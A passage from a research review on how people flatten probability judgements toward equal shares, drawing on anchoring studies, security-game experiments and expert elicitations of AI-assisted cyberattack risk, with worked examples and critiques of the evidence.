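Answers in the ten-bag version were 3.75 percentage points lower on average, and the drop was larger among people who reported more doubt. A default that gives each listed bag an equal share would produce this pattern, but if it explained all the flattening, the drop would have been larger. Across both versions, answers rose by only 0.64 points for each one-point rise in the correct probability, which leaves a weight of about 0.36 for everything else. If all of that weight had been on the equal share, lowering the share by 40 points should have lowered answers by about 14 points. By this rough calculation, only a quarter of the flattening depended on the number of bags listed. Some participants may have kept thinking of two possibilities, "A" and "not A", since they only had to enter a probability for bag A and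 the computer filled in the rest.

The working paper treats this result as evidence against random choice, the idea that people sometimes give an arbitrary answer. By 2023, Enke and Graeber were more cautious. They described their partition test results as mixed and accepted that their formula fits random choice as well as anchoring. If people reason properly with probability λ and otherwise pick a number at random, their average answer is the same as if they had always blended the reasoned answer with a random number.

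The evidence that doubt goes with flattening is stronger. In the 2023 article, 500 people did a similar task with bags and then said how certain they were that the best answer lay within one percentage point of their own. Among those with no doubt, answers rose by 0.71 points for each one-point rise in the correct probability. At 50% doubt, this fell to about 0.50. When Enke and Graeber replaced the numbers in the task with arithmetic expressions that people had to work out, reported doubt rose by 48% and answers became flatter, which suggests that difficulty causes flattening. However, even people who reported no doubt gave flattened answers, so either something besides doubt contributed or they didn't notice all of their own errors.

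Being less sure of their answers also predicted flatter forecasts when 1,000 people forecast the American stock market, a task closer to forecasting an AI incident. The benchmark was the historical frequency of each return, which isn't necessarily the right probability for the coming year. *Behavioral Attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2025) reports 30 experiments on many kinds of economic decision. In 93% of them, people who were less sure of their decisions responded significantly less to the facts that should have determined those decisions.

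Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich (2026), in *Inflation expectations and cognitive uncertainty*, gave 1,036 US residents a professional inflation forecast and varied how hard it was to read. People revised their own expectations less when the forecast was harder to read, as the doubt account predicts, but they didn't report significantly more uncertainty afterwards. Difficulty may therefore make people revise less without making them feel less sure. The measure of uncertainty may also have been too blunt. People estimated how often out of ten their prediction would miss by more than one percentage point, which mixes doubt about their own reasoning with uncertainty about inflation.

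The cause may differ from person to person. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) sorted people who had reported probabilities into types. One type weighted the prior and the new evidence about as Bayes' rule requires but made large random errors, and their median answers were close to correct. Another type was conservative and moved their answers too little in response to the evidence. Correcting everyone by the same amount would ignore this difference.

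The models are also hard to tell apart using average answers. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) compares a Bayesian model with one that compresses log odds by a fixed rule, using data from 75 people who priced gambles. Both models reproduced the general pattern of bias for most participants.

Asking the same question more than once would be more informative. Suppose a judge recalls 18 cases each time, and the underlying probability is 1%. If the judge misreads 5% of cases, repeated answers will average 5.9% with a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points. Under the Bayesian sampler, they will also average 5.9%, but with a standard deviation of only 2.1 points, because the prior adds the same amount every time. But an expert may remember the earlier answer and repeat it, which would hide the difference.

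### Numbers that someone else supplies

If flattening is a form of anchoring, a supplied anchor might affect answers in the same way as the ignorance prior. In *Anchoring and subjective belief distributions*, Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2025) studied how supplied anchors affect whole distributions, using two experiments with 1,467 participants. The 2024 working paper of the same title describes the first experiment, in which 732 Americans estimated the price of a hotel room in Rome. Some first said whether the average price was above or below $134, and others whether it was above or below $546. They then either gave a single estimate of the average or drew a full distribution as a histogram over 16 price ranges from $0 to $799.

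Among people who gave a single estimate, the average was $292 after the low anchor and $481 after the high one, a gap of $189. Among those who drew a distribution, the gap was about $80. Asking for a distribution therefore seems to reduce the effect of a supplied anchor, but it also gives people a partition to follow.

The anchors also made the distributions narrower. The average standard deviation was $151 without an anchor, $141 with the low anchor and $134 with the high one. A pull toward equal shares should widen them, since spreading probability evenly over all 16 ranges gives a standard deviation of about $230. The supplied anchors didn't act like an ignorance prior in this experiment.

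The distributions from the group that saw no anchor may show flattening. Their average was $363, between the true average of $279.50 and the $400 midpoint of the scale, but Americans may simply have expected Rome to be expensive. Holm and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's reported doubt and the spread of their distributions. This is only weak evidence against the doubt account, because people who drew a distribution first were later asked only how sure they were of a separate estimate of the average.

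Some flat answers may come from inattention. In the published article, Holm and colleagues report that inattentive participants produced flat distributions when they drew with a mouse and spiky ones when they typed in numbers.

Even for supplied anchors, it is unclear why people adjust too little. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2019), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, suggest that people avoid adjustments that feel extreme. In one study, 1,165 people predicted the total points in basketball games after seeing an expert's prediction. The last digit of each person's phone number determined how far they could move from that prediction. Of those allowed to move up to 6 points, 44% moved the full 6, while 57% of those allowed to move up to 15 points moved at least 6.

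This is hard to explain if people adjust step by step until they reach a plausible number, because a limit of 15 shouldn't make 6 any more plausible. Another theory is that an anchor changes how large other numbers feel, so the ends of the scale might have acted as extra anchors. To test this, Lewis and colleagues showed everyone the same range of numbers and varied only which answers could be selected, and the effect remained. If people also avoid the ends of a probability scale, they may avoid 1% partly because it is near the end. That would flatten answers even if nobody started from an equal share.

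Anchoring and Bayesian reasoning can also be the same process. Fumarola, Kusmierz and Dekker (2024), in *"Bayesian anchoring" and the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes*, model someone who thinks an initial guess might be exactly right, and otherwise expects the answer to be somewhere near it. After one piece of evidence, their estimate is

anchor + (1 − *P*) × *w* × (evidence − anchor)

where *P* is the probability, after seeing the evidence, that the anchor is exactly right, and *w* is the weight that the evidence would get if the anchor were only approximate. Suppose that *P* starts at one half, that an inexact anchor would typically be off by 3 units, and that the evidence has a standard error of 1 unit. Evidence 1 unit from the anchor then moves the estimate only 30% of the way, while evidence 4 units away moves it 90% of the way, because it makes an exactly correct anchor very unlikely.

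Fumarola and colleagues apply this to estimates of gains and losses. If it also held for probabilities, the flattening weight would be smaller when the evidence supported a probability far from the equal share, and a constant α would overcorrect the most extreme answers. More thinking doesn't necessarily reduce the bias. In their simulations, the bias persisted if the person restarted each time from their blended estimate. It disappeared quickly if they restarted from what the evidence suggested and the anchor was only approximate.

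### The same answers can look too cautious and too confident

Flattened answers are too cautious, yet many studies find that people are overconfident. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and found that the same data could support either conclusion, depending on how the researcher sorted them. In a made-up example with 300 events, the judges usually give the underlying probability but sometimes slip to a neighbouring answer.

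| Underlying probability | Judges answer 10% | Judges answer 50% | Judges answer 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (100 events) | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 50% (100 events) | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| 90% (100 events) | 0 | 20 | 80 |

In the top row, the average answer for events with an underlying probability of 10% is 18%, which is too cautious. In the first column, the judges answered 10% for 100 events, of which 80 really had a 10% chance and 20 had a 50% chance. About 18 of those 100 events will happen, so the judges look overconfident. The pattern is the same at the other end of the scale, where the average answer for the 90% events is 82%, and about 82% of the events the judges rated at 90% will happen.

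Nobody knows the underlying probability of an AI incident, so analysts checking calibration have to group events by the stated answer rather than by that probability. A panel can therefore look overconfident in the check even if its average answer for each event is too close to 50%.

An average can therefore need the opposite correction from a single answer. In the example, a single answer of 10% should be moved up to 18%. But if many judges assess an event whose true probability is 10%, and their errors are independent, their average will be close to 18% and should be moved down to 10%. Ariely and colleagues (2000) note that individual probability estimates are generally too extreme, though with clear exceptions, which is compatible with an average that is too moderate.

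The example also depends on its even mix of events. If all 300 had an underlying probability of 10%, about 10% of the events the judges put at 50% would happen, and the judges would seem to exaggerate the risk. Lists of serious AI incidents may be closer to this case, since most events on them are probably rare.

Harvey (1997) objected to random error as an explanation of overconfidence because its supporters seem to use "overconfidence" for a different phenomenon from the one psychologists had set out to explain. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three meanings of the word: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Moore and Healy found the last the most persistent.

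### When a cautious answer should stay

The cause matters because some shrinkage reflects real ignorance, and removing it makes the estimate worse. Suppose an engineer has followed 18 comparable deployments of an AI agent for a year, and none had a reportable data loss. If the engineer's prior is worth one imaginary deployment with a loss and one without, the engineer would answer 1/20, or 5%. An analyst who treated the whole gap between 5% and the observed rate of zero as flattening would correct the answer to 0%, which the 18 deployments can't justify.

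The engineer's prior may still be bad, since there is little reason to start at 50% for a rare event. If records of another 100 similar deployments showed two losses, combining them with the engineer's 18 would give 2/118, or about 1.7%. This estimate is lower because the engineer has replaced an arbitrary prior with evidence, and it still allows for losses too rare to show up in 18 cases.

Caution can also do less harm than random error. *Who is More Bayesian* found that people who weighted the evidence correctly but made large errors had a lower expected chance of winning than conservative people. Stretching a noisy judge's answers away from 50% would amplify the errors along with any real information in the answers.

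An analyst has the clearest case for removing the part of an answer that changes when only the list changes. To decide what to do with the rest, they need to know the judge's evidence and prior.

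## What do experiments with games show, and do their results carry over to expert judgement?

In a game, an experimenter can set the true probabilities and control how much of the evidence each player sees, which nobody can do for AI incidents. Researchers who design security patrols have run many such games, and some have built the linear form into their models of attackers, often with a flattening weight of around 0.5. In a yes/no question, that weight would turn an underlying probability of 1% into an estimate of 25.5%, so it matters whether it applies to experts.

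### A patrol that the attacker has watched

In a security game, a defender decides how often to guard each target, and an attacker who has watched the patrol then picks one to attack. The guards move at random, so the attacker may know how often they visit a target but not where they will be on a given day. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. Los Angeles International Airport has used software based on such games to schedule its security staff since 2007.

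The usual way to calculate the best patrol assumes that attackers perceive the probabilities correctly and choose the target with the highest expected payoff. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, relaxed both assumptions. In their model, the attacker sees the patrol's probabilities flattened by the linear form towards equal shares among the defender's possible actions. They also knew of the odds form, but their software could not easily handle it, so their use of the linear form is not evidence that it describes people better.

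They illustrate the game with two actions for each side. In each cell, the defender's payoff comes first.

| | Attacker plays c | Attacker plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Defender plays a | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender plays b | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Suppose the defender plays a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2. An attacker who perceives these probabilities correctly expects 0.8 points from c and 0.4 from d, so he plays c, which gives the defender 1.8 points on average. With α at 0.5, the attacker perceives the probabilities as 0.65 and 0.35, halfway to an even split. He then expects 0.65 points from c and 0.70 from d, so he switches to d, and the defender's average rises to 3.8.

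A defender who knows about the flattening can exploit it. Against an attacker who perceives the patrol correctly, the defender's best strategy is to play action a just under two thirds of the time, which earns about 3.67 points. If the attacker's α is 0.5, the defender can play a almost five sixths of the time and earn 3.83. But if the defender does this against an attacker with no flattening, the attacker plays action c and the defender earns only 1.83. In this game, wrongly assuming an α of 0.5 loses about eleven times as many points as correctly assuming it gains.

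### Eight doors and three guards

Pita and colleagues had 218 people play 2,960 games in which they tried to steal treasure from behind one of eight doors. The players in the main experiment were engineering students. Three pirates guarded three of the doors in each game, so if they covered all the doors equally often, each door would be guarded 37.5% of the time. The prizes ranged from 1 to 10 points, and players lost points if they chose a guarded door. They started with $8, won or lost 15 cents a point, and learned after each game whether the pirates had caught them.

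All the players knew the prizes and penalties, but some saw nothing of the patrol, some watched five rounds, some watched 20, and some were given the exact probability that each door would be guarded. Pita and colleagues expected α to be 1 for players who saw nothing and 0 for those who had the exact probabilities. They then compared how many points the defender earned with patrols designed for different values of α.

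When players saw nothing of the patrol, α = 1 worked best in all four versions of the game, which differed in their prizes and penalties. In one version, the defender's average rose from −1.46 points with the patrol for α = 0 to 0.70 with the patrol for α = 1. But someone who has seen nothing of a patrol has little reason to assume anything except equal shares, so this isn't evidence of bias. The players may not even have believed in equal shares. In three of the four versions, the patrol for α = 1 kept the guards permanently on the three doors with the biggest prizes, which would work against anyone who went for a big prize, whatever they thought about the guards.

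More surprisingly, even when attackers knew the patrol's exact probabilities, the patrol for a middle value of α earned more than the one for α = 0 in three of the four versions. In the first version, the patrol for α = 0.37 lost the defender an average of 0.33 points per game, while the standard patrol for perfectly rational attackers lost 2.19. The patrol for α = 0 did best in the remaining version, where one side's gain was always the other's loss.

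The standard patrol had a weakness unrelated to flattening, so its results don't establish that people flatten even the probabilities they can read off a screen. In the first version, six of the eight doors were worth about the same to the player, roughly 1.4 points each, and the patrol was designed on the assumption that players would settle this near-tie in the defender's favour. Only 12.5% of those with exact probabilities chose the door that the design relied on. Some of the other doors lost the defender up to 4.6 points, and a perfectly rational player with no flattening at all could easily have chosen one of them.

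Pita and colleagues allowed for this by designing patrols that protect against any choice within 2.5 points of the player's best option. The fairest test of α therefore compares two patrols that both have this protection. In the first two versions combined, the patrols with α at 0.37 and 0.54 did significantly better than those with α at 0. But in the first version, the two patrols were very similar. Raising α from 0 to 0.37 removed a 7% chance of a guard at each of two doors with a prize of only 1 point, and spread that time over more valuable doors. This would help against players who ignore small prizes, even if they perceive every probability correctly.

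Pita and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people struggle to find the best option when a patrol is complicated and nearly even. They found that moderately uneven patrols worked best, and proposed choosing α by how even the resulting patrol is. Because α is then chosen to help the defender, its best value need not match how much players flatten probabilities. The results also couldn't determine that best value precisely. In the first version, for example, every setting they list from 0.75 to 0.90 produces the same patrol.

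### Where the weight of 0.5 comes from

Pita, Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games*, came closer to measuring α. They showed 33 people five rounds of each patrol and gave no feedback until all 24 games were over. They assumed that players pick a door within a certain margin of what looks like the best one. The α that best fit the players' choices averaged 0.55 over four versions of the game.

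In a second experiment with 37 new players, Pita and colleagues added flattening to a model called BRQR, in which attackers choose better options more often but not always. The patrols with flattening earned the defender more in all four versions, and flattening values near 0.55 performed about the best. None of the differences was statistically significant.

Even if 0.55 is right, it may not be a bias, because a Bayesian who had seen only five rounds could give equal shares that much weight. Suppose a player starts by assuming an even patrol and gives that assumption as much weight as about six observed rounds. After five rounds, the weight on equal shares would be 6/11, or 0.55. After 20 it would be 6/26, or 0.23, and it would approach zero as the player saw more.

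Players who have exact probabilities lack this reason to flatten them, so they offer a cleaner test. *Sequential Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Karwowski, Mańdziuk and Żychowski, 2022) reports such a test, in which guards and attackers moved around a map for five steps. In the model, which Karwowski and colleagues had earlier tested only by computer, the attacker flattens the defender's probabilities at every step. If the defender has two options at each of two steps and takes a particular one 80% of the time, the real chance of that route is 64%. With α at 0.5, the attacker perceives 65% at each step, and so about 42% for the route. A simplified version, which suits faster software, flattens only the last step and gives 52%.

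Karwowski and colleagues analysed 1,056 plays of 16 games in which mathematics and computer science students in Warsaw played the attacker. The students had up to 15 minutes to study a map that showed the probability of each move by the guards. The defender's average payoff was −0.106 with the flattening model, −0.110 with the simplified version and −0.137 with the standard patrol. If flattening made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the flattening model and the standard patrol would occur nearly one time in five (p = 0.187, one-tailed).

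The evidence looks weaker still when the games are considered individually. The flattening patrol did better than the standard one in ten games, worse in five and the same in one. Two of the 16 games account for about three quarters of the total gain. Karwowski and colleagues say their results confirm that people have this bias, but the data are too weak to confirm it. They also set α to 0.5 in advance, so the experiment couldn't show whether 0.2 or 0.8 would have fitted better.

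Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, also used 0.5, but for simulated hackers. They trained a neural network to predict a defender's payoff from past attacks and tested it on 90 games about inspecting network traffic. Because Żychowski and Mańdziuk programmed the hackers to flatten probabilities, the network's success is not evidence of how people see probabilities.

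The table lists the weights from all these studies.

| Study | What attackers knew | α | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pita and colleagues, 2010 | Nothing about the patrol | 1 | Earned the defender most |
| Same | Five rounds | 0.37 and 0.54 | Correlations between players' results in trial games |
| Same | Five rounds | 0.75 | Chosen by hand for two versions |
| Same | 20 rounds | 0.03 and 0.41 | Correlations between players' results in trial games |
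| Same | 20 rounds | 0.25 | Chosen by hand for two versions |
| Same | Exact probabilities | A middle value in three versions, 0 in one | Earned the defender most |
| Pita and colleagues, 2011 | Five rounds | 0.55 | Fitted to players' choices |
| Karwowski and colleagues, 2022 | Exact probabilities | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2021 | Exact probabilities (simulated attackers) | 0.5 | Assumed |

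Most of the agreement on 0.5 comes from assumptions, because only one of these weights was fitted directly to people's choices of target. That weight comes from 33 people who had seen five rounds of each patrol.

A defender can also protect against human attackers without estimating α. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) introduced MATCH, a method that limits what the defender can lose when an attacker makes a mistake. In the usual setting, if the attacker loses 2 points through a mistake, the defender can't lose more than 2 from it. The short paper describes tests with 253 people and a version of MATCH that includes flattening, but gives no fitted α.

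Pita, John and colleagues reported fuller results in a longer paper with the same title. In this experiment, 363 people played 8,823 games with exact probabilities and 104 different sets of prizes and penalties. MATCH did as well as or better than BRQR in over 90% of them. Neither had a flattening weight, so the comparison doesn't count directly against flattening. According to *The Human Element* (Pita, 2012), the US Coast Guard has used MATCH to randomise its patrols. The comparison does mean that a patrol can work well against people without a correct model of how they perceive probabilities, so a patrol's success is weak evidence for the model behind it.

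### One choice, several explanations

Inferring α from choices is difficult because a choice depends on more than beliefs. For example, in the first version of the 2010 experiment, the patrol for α = 0 guarded door 3 about 21% of the time and door 7 about 55% of the time. Door 3 had a prize of 5 points and a penalty of 3, and door 7 had a prize of 10 and a penalty of 4. On average, door 3 was worth 3.3 points to the player and door 7 was worth 2.3.

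Suppose someone with the exact probabilities chooses door 7. There are at least three possible reasons:

- The player may flatten the probabilities. With α at 0.5, the doors seem guarded 29% and 46% of the time, which makes door 7 look worth 3.5 points and door 3 only 2.6. Any α above about 0.27 would be enough to make door 7 look better.
- The player may like risk. Someone who minds losing a point only a quarter as much as they enjoy winning one would value door 7 at 3.9 points and door 3 at 3.8, with no flattening.
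- The player may choose imprecisely. BRQR has a precision parameter, λ, which is zero for someone who chooses at random and rises as they choose better. With λ at 0.25, a player choosing between these two doors would pick door 7 about 44% of the time, again with no flattening.

One choice can't separate these explanations, and even many choices may not if the games are too similar. In the 2011 study, Pita and colleagues estimated λ from the same choices under different assumptions about α. The estimate was 0.12 with no flattening, 0.25 with α at 0.5, and 0.15 with α at 0.85. If the perceived values of two doors differ by 2 points, a λ of 0.12 means choosing the better one 56% of the time, and a λ of 0.25 means choosing it 62% of the time. Assuming more flattening can therefore make the same players look more careful.

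The fit of 0.55 didn't use λ, but it assumed a limit on how far from the best option a player might stray. It treated any choice within that limit as fully consistent with the model and any other choice as almost impossible. With a larger limit, a wider range of α would fit the same choices.

Errors in these parameters can leave a target poorly guarded. In the second 2011 experiment, BRQR used λ = 0.12, an average over all four versions of the game. In the fourth version, the resulting patrol guarded one door with a prize of 9 points only 15% of the time, and half of the 18 players chose that door. With an earlier estimate of λ = 0.76, the patrol had guarded it 44% of the time. An average λ can be badly wrong for a particular game, and an average α could likewise be badly wrong for a particular question.

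Risk also complicates the results of Karwowski and colleagues. Their flattening patrols caught players at the targets themselves more often than the standard patrol did. The researchers suggest that players underestimated the chance of getting caught there and so took more risks. But players who understood the odds might still have taken these risks, because they weren't playing for money and a leaderboard encouraged them to keep trying for a higher place.

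An experimenter could test for flattening by changing the prizes while keeping the patrol fixed. Flattening would leave the perceived probabilities the same, so a single value of α would have to fit players' choices across all the prizes. A more direct method is to ask players what they think the probabilities are.

### What players say they believe

*Central tendency bias in belief elicitation* (Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which players were asked for probabilities. In most versions, 379 people in Germany bid in an auction against a computer that chose its bid at random from a range such as 1 to 100, with every number equally likely. Players were told this in the instructions. After bidding, they divided 100% among five equal ranges of the computer's possible bids, and they could earn money for accuracy. The correct answer was 20% for each range.

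Only 27.4% of the players gave it. The average answers, from the lowest range to the highest, were 14%, 23%, 28%, 21% and 14%. Just over half (54.4%) reported beliefs with a single peak away from the two ends.

The players moved away from equal shares and towards the middle of the scale, which flattening can't explain. The evidence supported 20% for each range, and equal shares also give 20%, so both the linear and the odds form predict 20% whatever the value of α.

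Crosetto and colleagues checked several other explanations. Everyone had to pass a test on the rules, including questions about the chance that the computer's bid would fall in a given range. Many people made mistakes at first, but among those who got the easiest of these questions right first time, 52% still reported a peak. The payment rule can't easily explain the peak either, because it rewards cautious people for making their answers more even, and an even answer was already correct. Some players might have used the belief question as insurance against losing the auction, but only nine gave answers that strictly fitted this strategy.

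Players who thought the computer was less likely to bid low tended to bid higher themselves, with rank correlations of up to 0.34 in size, which suggests that at least some of the reported beliefs were real. But because the players bid first, some may have chosen answers that made their bid look reasonable.

The peak may be partly due to having a middle range to choose. Crosetto and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Fairley and colleagues, which used 20 ranges and still found that average beliefs peaked near the centre. They also cite a study by Kareev, Arnon and Horwitz-Zeliger in which people who learned a distribution from samples thought it less spread out than it was. Preferences for the middle appear in choices too. In a hide-and-seek game studied by Rubinstein, Tversky and Heller, hiders favoured central positions, even though seekers could exploit this. If treasure hunters had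 a similar preference among the eight doors, researchers using a model without it might wrongly attribute their choices to flattening.

This matters for questions with ordered answers, such as how much money an AI incident will cost. If the ranges run from the smallest loss to the largest, a pull towards equal shares would raise a low probability for the top range, while a pull towards the middle might lower it. The two could partly cancel out, and an analyst who corrected only for flattening would then set the probability of the worst losses too low. Crosetto and colleagues tested only a uniform distribution, so it is unclear how strong the pull towards the middle would be when the evidence already makes the top range unlikely.

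### From treasure hunters to experts

The games differ from an elicitation of AI risk in almost every way that could affect the weight.

| | Security games | Elicitation of AI incident risk |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | The experimenter sets it | Nobody knows it |
| Possibilities | A fixed set of targets on a screen | The analyst decides how to divide the future |
| Answer | A choice of target | A stated number |
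| Feedback | After each game or at the end of the session | After months or years, and rarely informative for rare events |
| Incentives | Small payments or a leaderboard | Hard to link to accuracy when events are rare |
| Expertise | Mostly students and online workers with brief instructions | Specialists with technical knowledge but few past incidents to learn from |
| Typical probabilities | About 20% to 65% for the doors most worth attacking | Often a few percent or less |

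The main advantage of games is that researchers know the true probability. When players are given exact figures, any gap between the actual chance of a patrol and what they believe it to be is an error. For an AI incident, researchers can't tell from a single answer whether it is flattened or well founded.

The equal share is also easier to identify in a game, though not certain. With three guards and eight doors, it would be 37.5%, but a player who looks at one door and thinks "guarded or not guarded" might start from 50% instead. With α at 0.5, a door guarded 21% of the time would seem guarded 29% of the time to a player starting from 37.5%, and 36% to one starting from 50%. The security studies assumed an even patrol and didn't test the alternative. An AI incident has no equivalent of doors to count, so the starting point is likely to be more ambiguous.

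An expert who states a probability doesn't have to weigh it against a prize, so their attitude to risk should distort the answer much less than it would distort a choice. But paying experts for accuracy can bring this distortion back. Crosetto and colleagues explain that, under the quadratic scoring rule they used, someone who dislikes risk can do better by reporting a more even distribution than they believe. An analyst who paid experts this way could therefore flatten their answers even if their beliefs were not flattened.

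The difference in feedback may matter less than it seems. Players in the 2010 games learned whether the pirates had caught them, but they had little chance to become calibrated, because getting caught once reveals little about a 55% chance of a guard, and the patrol could change between games. The 2010 and 2011 studies gave feedback at different times, but they also used different prizes and patrols, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of feedback.

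The experiments with games provide almost no evidence about expertise. None of them compared novices with people who plan or prevent attacks for a living, although the engineering students may have been good at arithmetic. The 2012 work on MATCH measured numeracy, but the short paper that mentions this gives no results for it. The experiments with mechanics and decision analysts described earlier are much more useful for judging the effect of knowledge, and in those the bias persisted among people who knew the subject.

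Rare events are the biggest obstacle to applying these results to expert judgement. The games included some rarely guarded doors, but we can learn little from players' choices about how they perceived those probabilities. In the first version of the 2010 game, the two doors with a 7% chance of a guard each had a prize of only 1 point. With α at 0.5, players would perceive that 7% as 22%, but this would lower the door's apparent value by less than half a point, and few players would have wanted these doors anyway. The longer MATCH study included two games with a 5% chance of a guard at the best door, but only to check whether people were paying attention. That door had the highest prize and the lowest penalty, so it would remain the obvious choice at any α below 1.

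Experts' answers rule out a direct transfer. With α at 0.5, the linear form can't produce an answer below 25% on a yes/no question, so an expert who says 5% can't have that weight. The odds form allows lower answers, but with α at 0.5 it would still turn an underlying 1% into about 9%. None of these game studies fitted the odds form, so its weight in this setting is unknown.

The games are better evidence about attackers than about the people who forecast attacks. Suppose an expert is estimating the chance that a criminal will use an AI agent to break into one of eight company systems, each with a different level of monitoring. If criminals perceive the monitoring as more even than it is, they may choose a well-defended system with valuable data more often than is in their interest. A good forecast would take that mistake into account. The expert's own estimate might also be flattened, but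 using the criminal's α to correct it would be a mistake, because the expert's error is separate and has its own weight.

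## How are AI incident risks elicited from lab staff and forecasters?

The ignorance prior depends on the response format, so anyone checking a published estimate for flattening needs to know exactly what the experts filled in. Researchers used widely different formats in 2025 and 2026.

### Four questions for every estimate

SaferAI, a research organisation, has published one of the most detailed procedures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* splits a scenario, such as a ransomware attack on a small company, into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the steps of the attack and the damage. Analysts first use past data to estimate a baseline for each, assuming the attackers get no help from AI. Experts then estimate how each figure would change if the attackers had an AI system of a given ability.

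The analysts describe that ability with about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark, a standard set of tests. For each task, the experts suppose it is the hardest the system can solve, meaning that the system succeeds at it more than 90% of the time and usually fails at anything harder. They might then estimate the probability that a crime group with full access to the system would develop a certain type of malware.

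The experts follow the IDEA protocol, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Each expert first studies the scenario and answers alone, with written reasons. The organisers then bring the group together to discuss the questions on which the answers differ most. After the discussion, each expert gives a second private answer, which need not match anyone else's, and the organisers combine these second answers. Each answer has four parts:

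1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. the best guess
4. how sure the expert is, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies within the range.

The four parts are meant to reduce overconfidence, not flattening. An expert who has just named a high and a low value may anchor on them when giving a best guess. For a rare event, the high value is usually much further from the best guess than the low one, so anchoring could push the best guess up.

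The organisers also give the experts forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, help by questioning the experts' reasoning during the discussion. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* doesn't report how well the experts did on the calibration exercises.

### What happens to the answers afterwards

The analysts treat each best guess as the most likely value and fit a curve around it that matches the expert's range. For probabilities they use a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 100%. This step can raise a low estimate even if the expert's answer was not flattened. For example, if an expert gives a best guess of 1% and is 90% sure that the true value lies between 0.35% and 4.6%, the fitted distribution peaks at 1% but has an average of about 2%. The analysts use the average to calculate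 the expected risk.

The higher figure is right if the expert meant 1% as the most likely value of an uncertain rate. But if they meant it as their overall probability, the fit has doubled their estimate.

For quantities such as damage, the analysts use a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

where the lowest and highest values are the limits of the fitted curve. If the limits are $50,000 and $1 million and the best guess is $100,000, the average is about $242,000. This is the same arithmetic as the linear form, with two thirds of the weight on the best guess and one third on the middle of the range. Anyone who wants to measure flattening in these studies should therefore use the experts' original answers, because the fitted averages would make the experts look more biased than they are.

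### Where a pull toward 50% would show up

Each step of an attack either succeeds or fails, so the ignorance prior for each step is 1/2. The prior for the whole attack depends on how many steps the analysts model. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question would give the attack a 50% chance of success if asked about it as a whole, but only about 3% if asked separately about five necessary steps.

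Flattening could also make AI look more or less helpful to attackers than the experts believe, because the baseline comes mostly from past data while the figure with AI comes from the experts. Suppose the baseline for a step is 25% and an expert thinks a weak AI system would make no difference. With α at 0.1 in the linear form, the expert would say 27.5%, which looks like a small increase. For a step with a baseline of 80%, the same expert would say 77%, as if AI made attackers slightly less likely to succeed.

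The experts see the no-AI baseline before they answer, which might weaken the pull toward 50% by giving them a different starting point. But anchoring on that baseline would keep their answers too close to it. In an earlier elicitation, from March 2025, the baseline for developing malware was 25%. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports average estimates of about 27% to 34% for the easiest task, across human panels and panels simulated by language models. An average of 27% could reflect a small real effect, flattening, or both, and the format gives no way to tell which.

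SaferAI's researchers tested whether a reviewer would accept the numbers he was given without question. They asked a cybersecurity expert to check twelve baseline probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. They also warned him that some values might be false.

| Step of the attack | Original value | False value | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | A little high, perhaps 60% |
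| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting data | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

He objected to all three false values, which is reassuring but weak evidence of real knowledge. Each false value was far from 50%, and correcting it meant moving toward 50% or past it, so a reviewer who pulled every number toward the middle would have objected in the same direction. Changing a true value of 90% to 60% would have been more informative, because real knowledge would lead a reviewer to raise the number and a pull toward the middle would not.

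### Nine experts, fifty estimates each

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this method to nine types of cyberattack. They used a human panel for only one, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part.

The scenario had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert made 50 estimates in each of two rounds. Each estimate consisted of four numbers, for a total of 200 per round. To save time, Murray and colleagues didn't ask about steps with a baseline of 85% or more. Superforecasters ran the online workshop between rounds.

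With so many related questions, earlier answers may influence later ones, as Prava and colleagues found in their expert questionnaires. Murray and colleagues noticed two odd sets of answers: one expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently having ignored it, and another gave the same estimate at all five levels of ability. Most of the experts' estimates rose with task difficulty, and Murray and colleagues suggest that seeing all five tasks at once may have encouraged this. If so, some of the differences between levels come from the form's layout.

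They also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group average, as one might expect if they knew their colleagues disagreed. The correlation averaged 0.38, but ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. The experts therefore used their ranges very differently, but this doesn't test their calibration, since the whole group could be wrong.

Murray and colleagues published the experts' reasons and the results for the risk models. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

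### One hundred points over five levels

Saeri and colleagues had 272 experts each choose the risks they knew about from a list of 24. For each risk they chose, the experts distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm it might cause in the five years to September 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

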